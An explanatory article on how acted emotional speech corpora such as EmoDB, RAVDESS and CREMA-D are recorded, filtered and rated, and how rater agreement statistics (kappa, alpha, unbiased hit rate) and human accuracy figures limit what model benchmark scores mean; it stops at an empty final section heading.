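# How rater agreement and human accuracy limit what benchmark scores mean: the case of acted emotional speech

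## How acted emotion speech corpora are recorded, labelled and scored

Speech emotion recognition is the task of identifying a speaker's emotion from the sound of the voice. Researchers test a model on clips already labelled with an emotion, such as "angry" or "sad", and count how often its answer matches the label. The clips come from published collections, or corpora. *Review and Comparative Analysis of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), a survey of 52 corpora, reports that more than 60% of all such corpora are acted, meaning that speakers said set sentences as if they were angry, afraid or bored.

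Acting gives a corpus's makers control. They can record in a quiet studio, have every speaker say the same words in every emotion, and know each label in advance because they chose it. But acted speech is less realistic. According to *Switchboard-Affect* (2025), models trained on acted clips do not generalise to everyday conversation, where emotion tends to be subtler. In *EmoDB 2.0*, Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues accept that actors exaggerate but still defend acted corpora, partly because clear expressions are useful for comparing recognition methods.

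Scores on these corpora differ widely, for people as well as for models. Burkhardt and colleagues report that recognition on EmoDB, a German corpus from Berlin, has been nearly perfect since the arrival of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language and speech models. Other corpora are much harder. In *Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Spoken Emotion Recognition*, Keesing, Watson and Witbrock ran the same five classifiers on fifteen corpora, always testing on speakers absent from the training data. One, a support vector machine using a standard set of acoustic measurements, scored 82.1% on EmoDB, 65.0% on the American corpus CREMA-D and 60.6% on RAVDESS, from Toronto. They give human accuracy as 84.3%, 40.0% and 62.5%, respectively. The classifiers predate transformers, so their scores are out of date, but the human figures are not. Berlin students are unlikely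 to hear emotion twice as well as Americans, so much of the gap must come from the clips and their labels, and therefore from how the makers produced them.

### From the actor to the released clip

Making an acted corpus starts with choosing the speakers. *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018) describes auditions in which 58 actors were each recorded in every emotion. Three investigators rated the auditions for accuracy, intensity and genuineness, and the 24 actors with the highest ratings returned to record the corpus. Actors who conveyed emotions poorly were therefore excluded before the corpus was recorded.

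Most acted corpora use a few neutral sentences and have every actor say each one in every emotion, so that listeners can't identify the emotion from the words. RAVDESS uses two seven-syllable sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door".

The experimenter then assigns an emotion, which is the clip's *intended emotion*. RAVDESS actors read the sentence and the emotion on a screen, heard a short story about a situation that would cause that emotion, and took as long as they needed to bring it on, using whatever technique they had trained in. They performed each emotion at normal and strong intensity, except neutral, which had one level.

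Acted speech corpora usually record more takes than they keep. RAVDESS actors could repeat a line until they were comfortable with it, and operators in a control room gave feedback when both of them found a take ambiguous. For TESS, a Toronto corpus with two actresses, Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller report in *Recognition of Emotional Speech for Younger and Older Talkers* that they selected 2,800 of 5,611 recordings. Three undergraduates and the experimenter each picked the most representative take of each item in each emotion. The experimenter's pick matched that of at least one student for 80% of the younger woman's sentences and 92% of the older woman's.

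In most corpora, the listening test comes after this choice. The makers recruit *raters* (also called annotators, coders, evaluators or judges), who listen to a clip and pick its emotion from a fixed list. The RAVDESS list had the corpus's eight emotions and the option "None of these are correct". RAVDESS raters sat alone in soundproofed booths and judged the voice alone, the face alone, or both together, until every file had ten ratings. The makers use the ratings to calculate the human recognition rate (how often raters name the intended emotion) and the inter-rater agreement (how often raters give the same clip the same label, even if it isn't the intended emotion). They then either publish every clip they tested or drop those the raters found unclear.

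### Two labels for one clip

After the listening test, a clip can have two labels, the intended emotion and the *perceived emotion*, which is what the raters say they hear. Researchers usually reduce the perceived emotion to a *panel label*, the emotion that most raters of the clip chose.

Researchers commonly treat the emotion listeners perceive as a good approximation of the emotion the speaker intended. Busso and Narayanan (2008) tested this assumption in *The expression and perception of emotions* by comparing speakers' judgements of their own recordings with those of naive listeners. In RAVDESS, the perceived and intended emotions clearly differ. When raters had only the voice, 29% of their answers to happy clips of normal intensity were "happy", compared with 80% when they could also see the face.

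In a hypothetical example, an actor records a sentence as sad, and six of ten raters label it neutral, three sad and one disgusted. The intended emotion is sad, but the panel's majority label is neutral. A model that answers "neutral" is correct according to the panel label and wrong according to the intended emotion, and the reverse is true for a model that answers "sad". Over a whole corpus, the same set of answers gets a different score depending on which label is used.

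CREMA-D includes both the intended emotions and the raters' judgements, so researchers can score a model against either. Keesing and colleagues discuss this choice explicitly and use the intended emotion. Other studies use the label chosen by the rater panel, and their scores are not directly comparable with scores based on the intended emotion. Keesing and colleagues' own table includes both kinds of score, because they follow earlier work in using the raters' labels for IEMOCAP, a corpus of acted dialogues.

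A panel label also depends on whether the raters heard the clip, saw it, or both. *Stimulus Modality Matters* points out that IEMOCAP's raters watched video with sound, while a speech model gets only the sound. A rater may have chosen "happy" because of a smile that can't be heard. CREMA-D's raters judged clips by sound alone, by picture alone and by both together, so one clip can have three panel labels besides its intended emotion. Some clips have no panel label because the raters split evenly. Studies that need one label per clip usually leave these out, which makes the test easier than recognising emotion in speech generally.

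### How the makers built six widely used corpora

The table sets out six corpora, each as its makers first released it. For RAVDESS it covers only the spoken, sound-only files.

| Corpus | Speakers | Sentences | Emotions | Raters | Source of the usual label | Clips removed after the listening test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoDB | 10 German actors | 10 | 7, with boredom | 20 students | Intended emotion | Yes: 281, leaving 535 |
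| RAVDESS | 24 professional actors | 2 | 8, with calm | 10 ratings per file, from a pool of 247 students | Intended emotion | None of 1,440 |
| CREMA-D | 91 actors | 12 | 6 | 2,443 people online | Intended emotion or panel label | None of 7,442 |
| TESS | 2 actresses | 1 phrase with 200 different last words | 7 | 56 students | Intended emotion | None of 2,800 |
| SAVEE | 4 men | 15 per emotion, 30 for neutral | 7 | 10 per speaker | Intended emotion | None of 480 |
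| IEMOCAP | 10 actors, in pairs | 3 scripts and 8 improvised scenes | 5 as targets, more as answers | At least 3 per utterance | Panel label | No set rule; clips without a panel label usually drop out in use |

EmoDB is the only one of the six corpora whose makers removed clips based on raters' answers. Ten actors spoke ten sentences in seven emotions, which makes 700 clips, and extra versions from actors who had more than one convincing portrayal brought the total to 817. The makers released only clips whose emotion at least 80% of raters had recognised. *A database of German emotional speech* (Burkhardt, Paeschke and colleagues, 2005) also mentions that more than 60% of listeners should find the clip natural. Nearly all the angry clips were kept but almost half of the sad ones were removed, so the original release has 127 angry clips and 62 sad ones. Selecting clips this way also raises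 the scores of both people and models. In 2025 the makers restored the 281 missing clips as EmoDB 2.0, although these and the original 535 add up to 816, one short of the 817 they say they recorded. The individual ratings are lost, and only averages per clip remain.

RAVDESS was filtered before any outside rater heard a clip, although its entry in the last column is "none". Three investigators went through all the takes, threw out those with hand movements or wrong words, and agreed on the best two of each production, based on how clearly they conveyed the assigned emotion and intensity. The 247 raters judged only the selected takes, and Livingstone and Russo do not report how many were rejected, so nobody can work out the human recognition rate for everything the actors produced. For speech models, it also matters that the investigators judged face and voice together. Some takes may have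 been chosen for the face, and their sound-only files can be quite unclear.

CREMA-D comes from a much broader group of speakers. *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)* (Cao, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) lists 48 men and 43 women aged 20 to 74, of several ethnic backgrounds. Each of the 2,443 raters judged 90 clips, 30 by sound, 30 by picture and 30 by both. Each clip has about ten ratings in each form, and 95% of the clips have more than seven. The makers released every clip they had sent out for rating, whereas EmoDB's release leaves out the poorly recognised ones. Lower recognition in CREMA-D is therefore weak evidence that its actors were worse than EmoDB's.

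The makers of TESS, like those of RAVDESS, did their filtering early. They fixed the set of 2,800 clips before running the listening test, in which 56 students recognised 82% of the emotions. TESS has only two speakers, women aged 26 and 64, so testing a model on a new voice means training it on one woman and testing it on the other. That may be why the best of Keesing and colleagues' classifiers reached only 55.1% on clips that people find easy.

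A model could classify many SAVEE clips correctly from their wording, without using the tone of voice. According to *Corpus design*, from the University of Surrey's centre for research on vision and speech (CVSSP), each emotion has three sentences common to all emotions, two written to fit it and ten that occur with that emotion only. One of the anger sentences is "Who authorized the unlimited expense account?" SAVEE's makers re-recorded the common sentences and those written to fit an emotion as neutral, which is why neutral has twice as many clips, but the ten others have no neutral version. The raters also had help. Before the test they went through slides with pictures, sound files and a short film for each emotion, according to CVSSP's *Subjective evaluation*, and some of them knew the speakers personally. With both sound and picture, at least eight raters in ten recognised the emotion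 in 441 of the 480 clips. SAVEE kept the other 39, which EmoDB's rule would have excluded.

Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) wanted the emotion in *IEMOCAP* to arise from conversation, so they had seven professional actors and three drama students perform scenes in pairs. Three scenes came from plays, which the makers chose after reading more than a hundred, and eight were improvised. In one improvisation, an airline has lost a passenger's bag and offers $50 for it; the passenger is to be furious and the airline employee calm. These instructions cover a whole scene, and emotion varies within a scene, so individual utterances have no intended emotion of their own. The labels come from raters, at least three for each utterance according to the University of Southern California, which hosts the corpus. The raters could also choose emotions that no actor had been asked for, such as fear and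 surprise. The "human accuracy" of 73.8% on IEMOCAP in Keesing and colleagues' table therefore measures agreement with a panel, not how often people detect what an actor meant.

### Accuracy, unweighted average recall and chance

*Accuracy* is the number of clips a model gets right divided by the number of clips. It is easy to understand, and it misleads when some emotions have many more clips than others, because the big categories dominate. Most papers on speech emotion therefore report *unweighted average recall*, or UAR. The recall for an emotion is the share of that emotion's clips that the model gets right. With K emotions and recalls r₁ to r_K,

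UAR = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

so that every emotion counts the same, however few clips it has.

SAVEE has 120 neutral clips and 60 for each of six other emotions. Suppose a model labels 108 of the neutral clips correctly, and 30 of the 60 in every other category. Its accuracy is (108 + 180) / 480, or 60%. Its recall is 0.9 for neutral and 0.5 for each of the other six categories, so its UAR is 3.9 / 7, or 55.7%. Accuracy is about four points higher because it gives more weight to neutral, the largest category, where the model does best.

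The *chance level* is the score a model would get without using the audio. If a model ignores the clip and gives each emotion as its answer with some fixed probability, its expected recall for each emotion equals that emotion's probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the expected UAR over K emotions is 1/K, whatever the probabilities are. The chance level is therefore 12.5% for the eight emotions of RAVDESS, 14.3% for the seven of EmoDB, TESS and SAVEE, 16.7% for the six of CREMA-D, and 25% for IEMOCAP, which Keesing and colleagues reduce to four emotions.

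Accuracy has no such fixed floor. A model that answers "neutral" to every SAVEE clip has an accuracy of 25% and a UAR of 14.3%. On EmoDB, answering "angry" every time gives an accuracy of 23.7%, because a large share of the angry clips were kept in the corpus. On the four-emotion version of IEMOCAP, answering "neutral" every time gives 30.9%.

The two measures are sometimes confused. Keesing and colleagues label their whole results table as UAR, yet describe the human column as the average accuracy of a rater. The difference doesn't matter for TESS, which has 400 clips of each emotion, but it can for SAVEE, where neutral has double weight.

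### Questions to put to the documentation

*Review and Comparative Analysis of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition* has a sensible list of what a corpus should document, including the number of speakers, the clips per emotion, the people who labelled them and the reliability of the labels. It omits takes that the makers rejected and clips that they removed. These may matter most when interpreting a score, and are worth checking before using one.

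1. Does the label come from the actor's instructions or from raters? If from raters, did they hear the clip, see it, or both? Where the corpus offers several labels, the paper that reports the score has to name the one it used.
2. How many takes did the actors record for each released clip, and who chose among them? "The makers selected the best" means a filter of unknown strength.
3. Did the makers remove clips after the listening test? By what rule, and can anyone still get the removed clips?
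4. Which version and which part of the corpus did the study use? A result on EmoDB can refer to 535 clips or to 816. RAVDESS has 7,356 files, of which only 1,440 are speech without a picture; the rest are video or song.
5. Who were the raters, how many heard each clip, and did anyone train them first? SAVEE's figures come from students who had just studied examples, which is a different measurement from one on untrained listeners.
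6. Which answers count as correct? Livingstone and Russo did not expect raters to tell calm from neutral, so they accepted either answer for both. A model that has to separate the two faces a harder test than the raters did.
7. Can one download the individual ratings, or only averages? Without them nobody can recompute agreement or try another labelling rule.
8. Do the words differ from one emotion to the next, and how many clips does each emotion have?

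## Measuring how far raters agree and how often they are right

A listening test produces two results, the human recognition rate and inter-rater agreement, and papers sometimes quote one where the other belongs. Calculating the recognition rate requires knowing which emotion the actor was told to express. Agreement is calculated from the raters' answers alone, so raters can agree and all be wrong. Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* that even a perfectly consistent panel may be labelling something other than the emotion the actor was told to express.

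Suppose five raters hear six clips, two each of anger, sadness and neutral speech, and choose one of those three labels for each clip.

| Clip | Intended emotion | Answers "angry" | Answers "sad" | Answers "neutral" | Agreement on the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angry | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Angry | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Sad | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Sad | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Neutral | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
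| 6 | Neutral | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| All | | 9 | 5 | 16 | 0.7 |

Of the 30 answers, 22 match the intended emotion, so the recognition rate is 73%. On clip 4, four of the five raters agree on "neutral", although the actor was playing sad.

### Percent agreement and chance

For two raters, *percent agreement* is the share of clips to which both gave the same label. For more than two, it is the share of rater pairs that gave the same label, averaged over clips. Five raters make ten pairs on each clip. On clip 2, the four who answered "angry" make six matching pairs, so agreement on that clip is 6/10. The average over the six clips is 70%.

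Some papers use "agreement" to mean the average share of raters who chose a clip's most popular label. By that definition, the same data in the example give 25 answers out of 30, or 83%. An agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret without a definition.

Raters who guess will also agree sometimes, and the fewer labels they have, the more often this happens. Kappa statistics subtract the agreement expected by chance. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the chance agreement,

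κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa's numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and its denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

If two raters agree on 60% of clips and each uses five emotions equally often, they would agree by chance on 5 × 0.2² = 20% of clips, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.50. With the same 60% agreement but only two labels, say "neutral" and "emotional", used equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.20.

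Chance agreement also rises when raters rely heavily on one label. Two raters choosing among five emotions will agree by chance on 50% of clips if each answers "neutral" 69% of the time and spreads the remaining answers evenly over the other four. So a corpus in which most speech sounds neutral tends to have a low kappa even if its raters often agree.

### Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

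*Cohen's kappa* is for two raters who have both labelled every clip. If rater A gives emotion k to a share a_k of the clips and rater B gives it to a share b_k, then

Pₑ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_Kb_K

Each rater's own habits enter the calculation. Researchers also use Cohen's kappa to compare two sets of answers from the same person.

*Fleiss' kappa* is for a fixed number of ratings per clip, three or ten for example, and different people may rate different clips. This suits RAVDESS, where every clip has ten ratings from a changing group of students. If n_k of a clip's n raters chose emotion k, agreement on that clip is

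[n₁(n₁ − 1) + … + n_K(n_K − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

For clip 2 this gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, the same result as counting pairs. Pₒ is the average over all clips. For chance agreement, one pools all the ratings, takes the share p_k that went to each emotion, and adds up the squares:

Pₑ = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

The raters in the example answered "angry" 9 times, "sad" 5 times and "neutral" 16 times. Chance agreement is therefore 0.300² + 0.167² + 0.533² = 0.402, and kappa is (0.700 − 0.402) / (1 − 0.402) = 0.50.

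*Krippendorff's alpha* uses disagreement instead. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For emotion labels, Dₒ is the share of pairs that don't match, averaged over clips with each clip weighted by its number of ratings. Dₑ is the chance that two ratings picked at random from the whole pool differ. With N ratings in all, N_k of them for emotion k,

Dₑ = 1 − [N₁(N₁ − 1) + … + N_K(N_K − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

In the example, Dₒ is 0.30, Dₑ is 1 − (9 × 8 + 5 × 4 + 16 × 15) / (30 × 29) = 0.618, and alpha is 0.51. Alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because there are only 30 ratings. When every clip has the same number of ratings, the difference is exactly (1 − κ) / N, where N is the total number of ratings, so it is negligible for a corpus with thousands of ratings.

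Alpha has the practical advantage of allowing clips to have different numbers of ratings, as they do in CREMA-D. A clip with only one rating is left out because it has no second rating to compare. Du and Hoste (2025) write in *Another Approach to Agreement Measurement and Prediction with Emotion Annotations* that kappa is usually used for categories, whereas alpha can also handle ordered and numerical scales, such as a rating of how positive a speaker sounds.

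None of these formulas uses the emotion the actor intended. If all five raters in the example had heard clips 3 and 4, the sad ones, as neutral, they would have agreed perfectly on both. Fleiss' kappa for the whole test would have risen from 0.50 to 0.71, but the recognition rate would have fallen from 73% to 60%.

### Proportion correct and the unbiased hit rate

Papers also call the human recognition rate *proportion correct*, the hit rate or human accuracy. Researchers can calculate it for a clip, an emotion or a whole corpus.

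Its weakness is that it does not account for how often raters use each label. In the example, raters got 9 of 10 answers right for each of the angry and neutral clip types. But they answered "angry" only 9 times, always correctly, and "neutral" 16 times, 7 of them wrongly. A rater who answers "neutral" whenever unsure will score well on neutral clips without being good at recognising them.

Raters who favour one label get fewer clips of the other emotions right. If every emotion has equally many clips, pure guessing gives the same average accuracy whichever label a rater favours, so the habit inflates accuracy only for the favoured emotion. In a corpus with extra neutral clips, such as SAVEE, overusing "neutral" can also raise overall accuracy.

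In 1993 the psychologist H. L. Wagner proposed the *unbiased hit rate* as a correction. It multiplies the share of an emotion's clips that raters recognise by the share of that label's uses that are right:

Hᵤ = (hits / ratings of clips with that intended emotion) × (hits / uses of that label)

| Emotion in the example | Proportion correct | Share of the label's uses that are right | Unbiased hit rate |
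|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 9/10 | 9/9 | 0.90 |
| Sad | 4/10 | 4/5 | 0.32 |
| Neutral | 9/10 | 9/16 | 0.51 |

Anger and neutral have the same proportion correct but very different unbiased hit rates. The two measures also have different chance levels, so their values are not directly comparable. With eight equally common emotions and raters who use each label equally often, random answers give a proportion correct of 1/8 and an unbiased hit rate of 1/64.

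Real raters overuse and underuse labels a good deal. *Introducing the Geneva Multimodal Expression Corpus for experimental research on emotion perception* (Bänziger, Mortillaro and Scherer, 2011) gives the full table of answers, or confusion matrix, for 154 portrayals of 17 emotions. The raters could also answer "neutral", although no actor had been asked to portray it. With sound alone, they chose "neutral" in 202 of 3,080 answers, and all 202 counted as errors. In a corpus with neutral clips, the same habit would have produced some correct answers.

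Raters in that sound-only test had similar proportions correct for elated joy (28%) and contempt (24%), but they underused the label "joy" and overused "contempt". They chose "joy" 117 times when 220 answers concerned joyful clips, and 53% of those choices were right. They chose "contempt" 181 times when only 100 answers concerned contemptuous clips, and 13% of those choices were right. The unbiased hit rates are 0.17 for joy and 0.06 for contempt.

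Bänziger and her co-authors nevertheless don't think the unbiased hit rate is ideal for acted speech. It treats the intended emotion as the only true answer, but actors who work from their own memories don't produce textbook expressions. In their data, 27% of sound-only answers to hot anger were "irritation". The unbiased hit rate penalises that understandable mistake twice, as a miss for hot anger and as a wrong use of "irritation". It also doesn't show why a score is low, since missed clips and overuse of a label can produce the same number. They recommend publishing the confusion matrix, from which a reader can calculate either measure. This seems right, and it takes the makers of a corpus almost no work.

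### What the RAVDESS raters heard

In the RAVDESS rating study, each of the 247 student raters spent about an hour judging 298 of the 7,356 files (174 spoken and 124 sung). For each file, they named the emotion and rated its strength and genuineness. Livingstone and Russo collected ten emotion judgements per file, 73,560 in total, of which 14,400 were on sound-only speech.

For speech, raters named the intended emotion in 62% of their answers when they had only the sound, 72% with only the face, and 80% with both. The article's discussion gives 60%, 75% and 80% because those figures average speech and song. Two papers can therefore correctly quote different human accuracy figures from the same RAVDESS ratings.

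The average conceals a very wide spread between emotions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for speech.

| Emotion | Voice only, normal intensity | Voice only, strong intensity | Face and voice, normal intensity | Face and voice, strong intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91 | – | 88 | – |
| Angry | 59 | 91 | 75 | 94 |
| Calm | 79 | 75 | 73 | 72 |
| Surprised | 62 | 74 | 82 | 86 |
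| Fearful | 59 | 73 | 77 | 79 |
| Disgusted | 50 | 54 | 89 | 88 |
| Sad | 34 | 62 | 56 | 81 |
| Happy | 29 | 44 | 80 | 84 |
| All | 58 | 67 | 77 | 83 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

With the voice alone, raters recognised 91% of strong anger and 44% of strong happiness. Seeing the face as well closed most of the gap for happiness and disgust, presumably because a smile or a wrinkled nose is easier to see than to hear. Strong intensity made sadness and anger much easier to recognise but hardly helped with disgust.

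Agreement follows a similar pattern. With sound alone, Fleiss' kappa is 0.41 for normal intensity and 0.52 for strong intensity. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement, Pₒ = Pₑ + κ(1 − Pₑ). If raters used each label about as often as the emotion occurred, chance agreement (Pₑ) on the normal clips was about 16%. A kappa of 0.41 then means that two students hearing the same clip gave the same answer about half the time.

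These figures are slightly inflated because Livingstone and Russo counted calm as a correct answer for neutral clips, and vice versa. The two emotions make up 288 of the 1,440 sound-only speech clips, or one in five. Under this rule, a listener who guesses at random among the eight emotions would get 15% right instead of 12.5%.

How much the rule raised the 62% depends on how often raters mixed up calm and neutral. If, hypothetically, half of the accepted answers to calm and neutral clips had named the other emotion, a strict count would give 54%. Comparing a model's strict eight-way score with the 62% understates how well the model does relative to the raters. The rule presumably affects agreement too, because Livingstone and Russo applied it when calculating kappa. They report the same kappa, 0.58, for neutral and calm speech.

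Even with this allowance, raters overused the labels neutral and calm. Across all the ways of presenting the clips, they labelled sad clips neutral or calm in 17% of their answers and happy clips neutral or calm in 14%. Correcting for this overuse with the unbiased hit rate changes the ranking of the emotions. For speech, neutral has the highest proportion correct, 87% against 81% for anger, but anger has the higher unbiased hit rate, 0.64 against 0.60. For speech as a whole, the unbiased hit rate is 0.53 and the proportion correct is 72%.

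Accuracy also varied widely between clips. Across all three ways of presenting them, the median spoken clip had eight correct answers out of ten. The mean was lower, at 72%, because a minority of clips misled most of the raters. Only six of the 24 actors averaged 75% or more for speech.

Raters disagree partly because the same person doesn't always give the same answer twice. Livingstone and Russo recruited another 72 students, who judged 102 files, took a twenty-minute break and judged the same files again in a different order. For speech, 70% of the answers were right the first time and 72% the second. Cohen's kappa between a rater's two answers was 0.70 for normal intensity and 0.76 for strong. Fleiss' kappa between different raters, over the same three ways of presenting speech, was 0.53 for normal intensity and 0.62 for strong.

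Raters agree with their own earlier answers more than with other people's, but far from perfectly. The average kappa over all the files was 0.73, which, with chance agreement of about 15%, implies that raters repeated their answer roughly 77% of the time. Some may have remembered what they answered twenty minutes earlier, in which case the true consistency is lower. One of Du and Hoste's raters labelled a set of video clips again after 114 and 290 days, and still matched their own labels more often than different raters matched each other.

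### What the CREMA-D raters heard

Cao, Cooper and colleagues (2014) report that CREMA-D's 2,443 online raters recognised the intended emotion 40.9% of the time from the voice, 58.2% from the face and 63.6% from both. The voice-only figure is close to the 40.0% that Keesing and colleagues use as the human score. All these figures count individual ratings.

According to the same article, raters recognised neutral best, followed by happy, anger, disgust, fear and sad. That order can mislead anyone working on speech. Singh, Cao and Liu (2025), in *CHUCKLE*, a study of whether models learn better when they start with clips that people find easy, give the match between intended and panel labels for each emotion:

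| Presentation | Neutral | Angry | Fearful | Disgusted | Happy | Sad | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 95.7% | 60.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% | 16.4% | 41.6% |
| Face | 91.8% | 65.4% | 51.6% | 63.4% | 95.6% | 33.4% | 64.3% |
| Both | 95.7% | 74.7% | 64.8% | 74.4% | 94.8% | 32.3% | 72.2% |

The order in the 2014 article applies to face and voice together. With the voice alone, happiness drops from second place to fifth. For sadness, the panel label matches the intended emotion in 16.4% of clips, slightly below the 16.7% expected from random choice among six emotions. Together with the near-perfect score for neutral, this looks very much like a stronger version of the overuse of "neutral" found in RAVDESS. CREMA-D's actors may also have played sadness quietly, and people are often quiet when they're sad.

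Singh and her co-authors, who include the first author of CREMA-D, also sort the 7,442 clips by how the raters' choice relates to the actor's instructions. (The counts fit the voice-only ratings, since the share of clear matches is exactly the 41.6% in the table.)

| Group | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear choice by the raters, same as the intended emotion | 3,099 | 41.6% |
| Clear choice by the raters, different from the intended emotion | 3,699 | 49.7% |
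| No clear choice, several raters named the intended emotion | 464 | 6.2% |
| No clear choice, intended emotion not among the answers that several raters gave | 180 | 2.4% |

In the largest group, 3,699 clips, the raters settled on one emotion but the actor had been playing another. "Clear" probably means only that one emotion got more votes than any other, since so few clips fall outside the first two groups. Even so, this group is the strongest evidence here that agreement and accuracy are different things. A model that perfectly reproduced the panel's choices would be wrong about the intended emotion on half of CREMA-D.

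The 644 ambiguous clips are a smaller problem, but dropping them because they have no usable panel label raises the match rate from 41.6% to 45.6%, even though the raters' answers stay the same.

### One listener or a whole panel

"Human accuracy" can refer to individual ratings or to the label a panel chooses by vote. In Emozionalmente, an Italian corpus of 6,902 acted clips with five ratings each, Giordano and colleagues found that 66.4% of individual ratings matched the intended emotion, compared with 79.1% of panel labels. Both figures come from the same ratings, so the 12.7-point difference is due to voting.

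Voting improves accuracy when the intended emotion is the most common answer to a clip and reduces it when another emotion is more common. If the intended emotion is sadness, and 60% of listeners hear the clip as sad while the others are split among several emotions, a single listener is wrong 40% of the time, but a panel of ten will nearly always choose "sad". If 50% hear it as neutral and 40% as sad, a single listener is right 40% of the time, but a larger panel is more likely to choose "neutral". Even a very large panel would therefore not reach 100% accuracy, because it would get right only the clips for which the intended emotion is the most common answer.

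This explains a difference between the corpora. The table sets the accuracy of single ratings beside that of panel labels.

| Corpus and presentation | Single ratings | Panel labels | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emozionalmente, voice | 66.4% | 79.1% | 12.7 points |
| CREMA-D, face and voice | 63.6% | 72.2% | 8.6 points |
| CREMA-D, face | 58.2% | 64.3% | 6.1 points |
| CREMA-D, voice | 40.9% | 41.6% | 0.7 points |

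Combining raters' votes barely improves accuracy on CREMA-D's voice-only clips, because raters tend to make the same errors. Most listeners don't hear the emotion the actor was trying to convey, so a bigger panel wouldn't average the errors out.

In Emozionalmente, agreement is a much better guide to accuracy. Giordano and colleagues divided the clips by how the five votes fell:

| Votes for the leading emotion | Clips | Panel label matches the intended emotion |
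|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1,792 | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,909 | 87.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 2,070 | 66.3% |
| Tie for the lead | 715 | 60.3% |
| 2 of 5, ahead of all others | 416 | 48.1% |

Whenever all five raters agreed, they agreed on the right answer. This may not hold in another corpus, given the 3,699 clear mismatches in CREMA-D. For tied clips, a fixed rule chose the panel label from the tied emotions by their position in the list. A different rule would change some of these 715 labels, and therefore the score of a model tested on them.

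The RAVDESS figure of 62% measures how often one student, hearing a clip once, names the intended emotion. It does not directly measure how well ten students would do by voting, and a paper that compares it with CREMA-D's 41.6% is mixing two measures.

### What the thresholds for kappa and alpha rest on

Papers often describe a kappa with a word such as "moderate". These labels come from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 divided the scale into bands: up to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They called the bands "clearly arbitrary" and did not derive them from data or theory. Livingstone and Russo use the labels to describe RAVDESS. Its sound-only clips of normal intensity have a kappa of 0.41, which counts as "moderate" but would have been "fair" if it were 0.01 lower.

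Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on the analysis of texts and media, proposed stricter limits for alpha. He advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha above 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below 0.667. These limits are conventions too. He argued that the required level should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, which is sensible, but the number 0.667 doesn't follow from that principle.

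Almost no emotion corpus meets that standard. Du and Hoste cite a kappa of 0.27 for IEMOCAP and an alpha of 0.25 for CMU-MOSEI, a large collection of online videos. In their own test, four trained students labelled 94 short YouTube clips with seven emotions, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.19 for silent video to 0.32 for text, with 0.27 for sound. Emozionalmente has an alpha of 0.476. Removing ratings that listeners had flagged for poor sound raised it only to 0.501, so bad recordings aren't the main cause of the low agreement. The Thai corpus THAI-SER passes 0.667, at 0.692, but only after its makers filtered the data.

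Du and Hoste raise several objections to judging corpora this way. The number of raters and categories affects how one should read a kappa, so a single set of bands can't suit every study. Kappa also drops when one category is very common, as with the two raters who answered "neutral" 69% of the time. And it changes when raters favour different categories, sometimes rising as their preferences diverge. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of clips and choose between "neutral" and "sad". If both answer "neutral" half the time, Cohen's kappa is 0.40. If one answers "neutral" for 65% of the clips and the other for 35%, chance agreement is lower and kappa rises to 0.45.

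On ordered scales, alpha also depends on how heavily small disagreements count. Du and Hoste's raters also judged on a five-point scale how positive or negative each speaker sounded. For sound alone, alpha was 0.23 when any two different answers counted as equally far apart, and 0.48 when the calculation took the order of the scale into account. Both values are valid, but readers can compare them with alpha for another corpus only if they know which setting the researchers used.

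Du and Hoste propose reporting how far apart the raters' answers were. On that five-point scale, pairs of raters listening to the same clip gave the same answer 50% of the time and were one point apart in another 39%. These figures look much better than an alpha of 0.23, but people who mostly choose the middle of a scale will often be within a point of each other by chance, and the measure doesn't correct for that. It is useful alongside kappa or alpha but a poor replacement for them.

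A more basic objection is that the thresholds suit tasks where careful raters should find the right answer and disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. With emotional speech, raters may disagree because the clip is ambiguous. Discarding every corpus below 0.667 would leave researchers with mostly the easy ones. Low agreement lowers the highest score a model can reach against the raters' labels, but the size of the drop depends on the votes for each clip and can differ considerably between two corpora with the same kappa.

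Livingstone and Russo also report that every kappa in their study differs significantly from chance (p < 0.001). With thousands of clips, even a very small kappa would pass that test, so significance is not evidence of good agreement. Raw agreement, chance agreement and a kappa for each emotion are more informative, and the same ratings are enough to calculate them all.

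## Working out the highest score the labels allow

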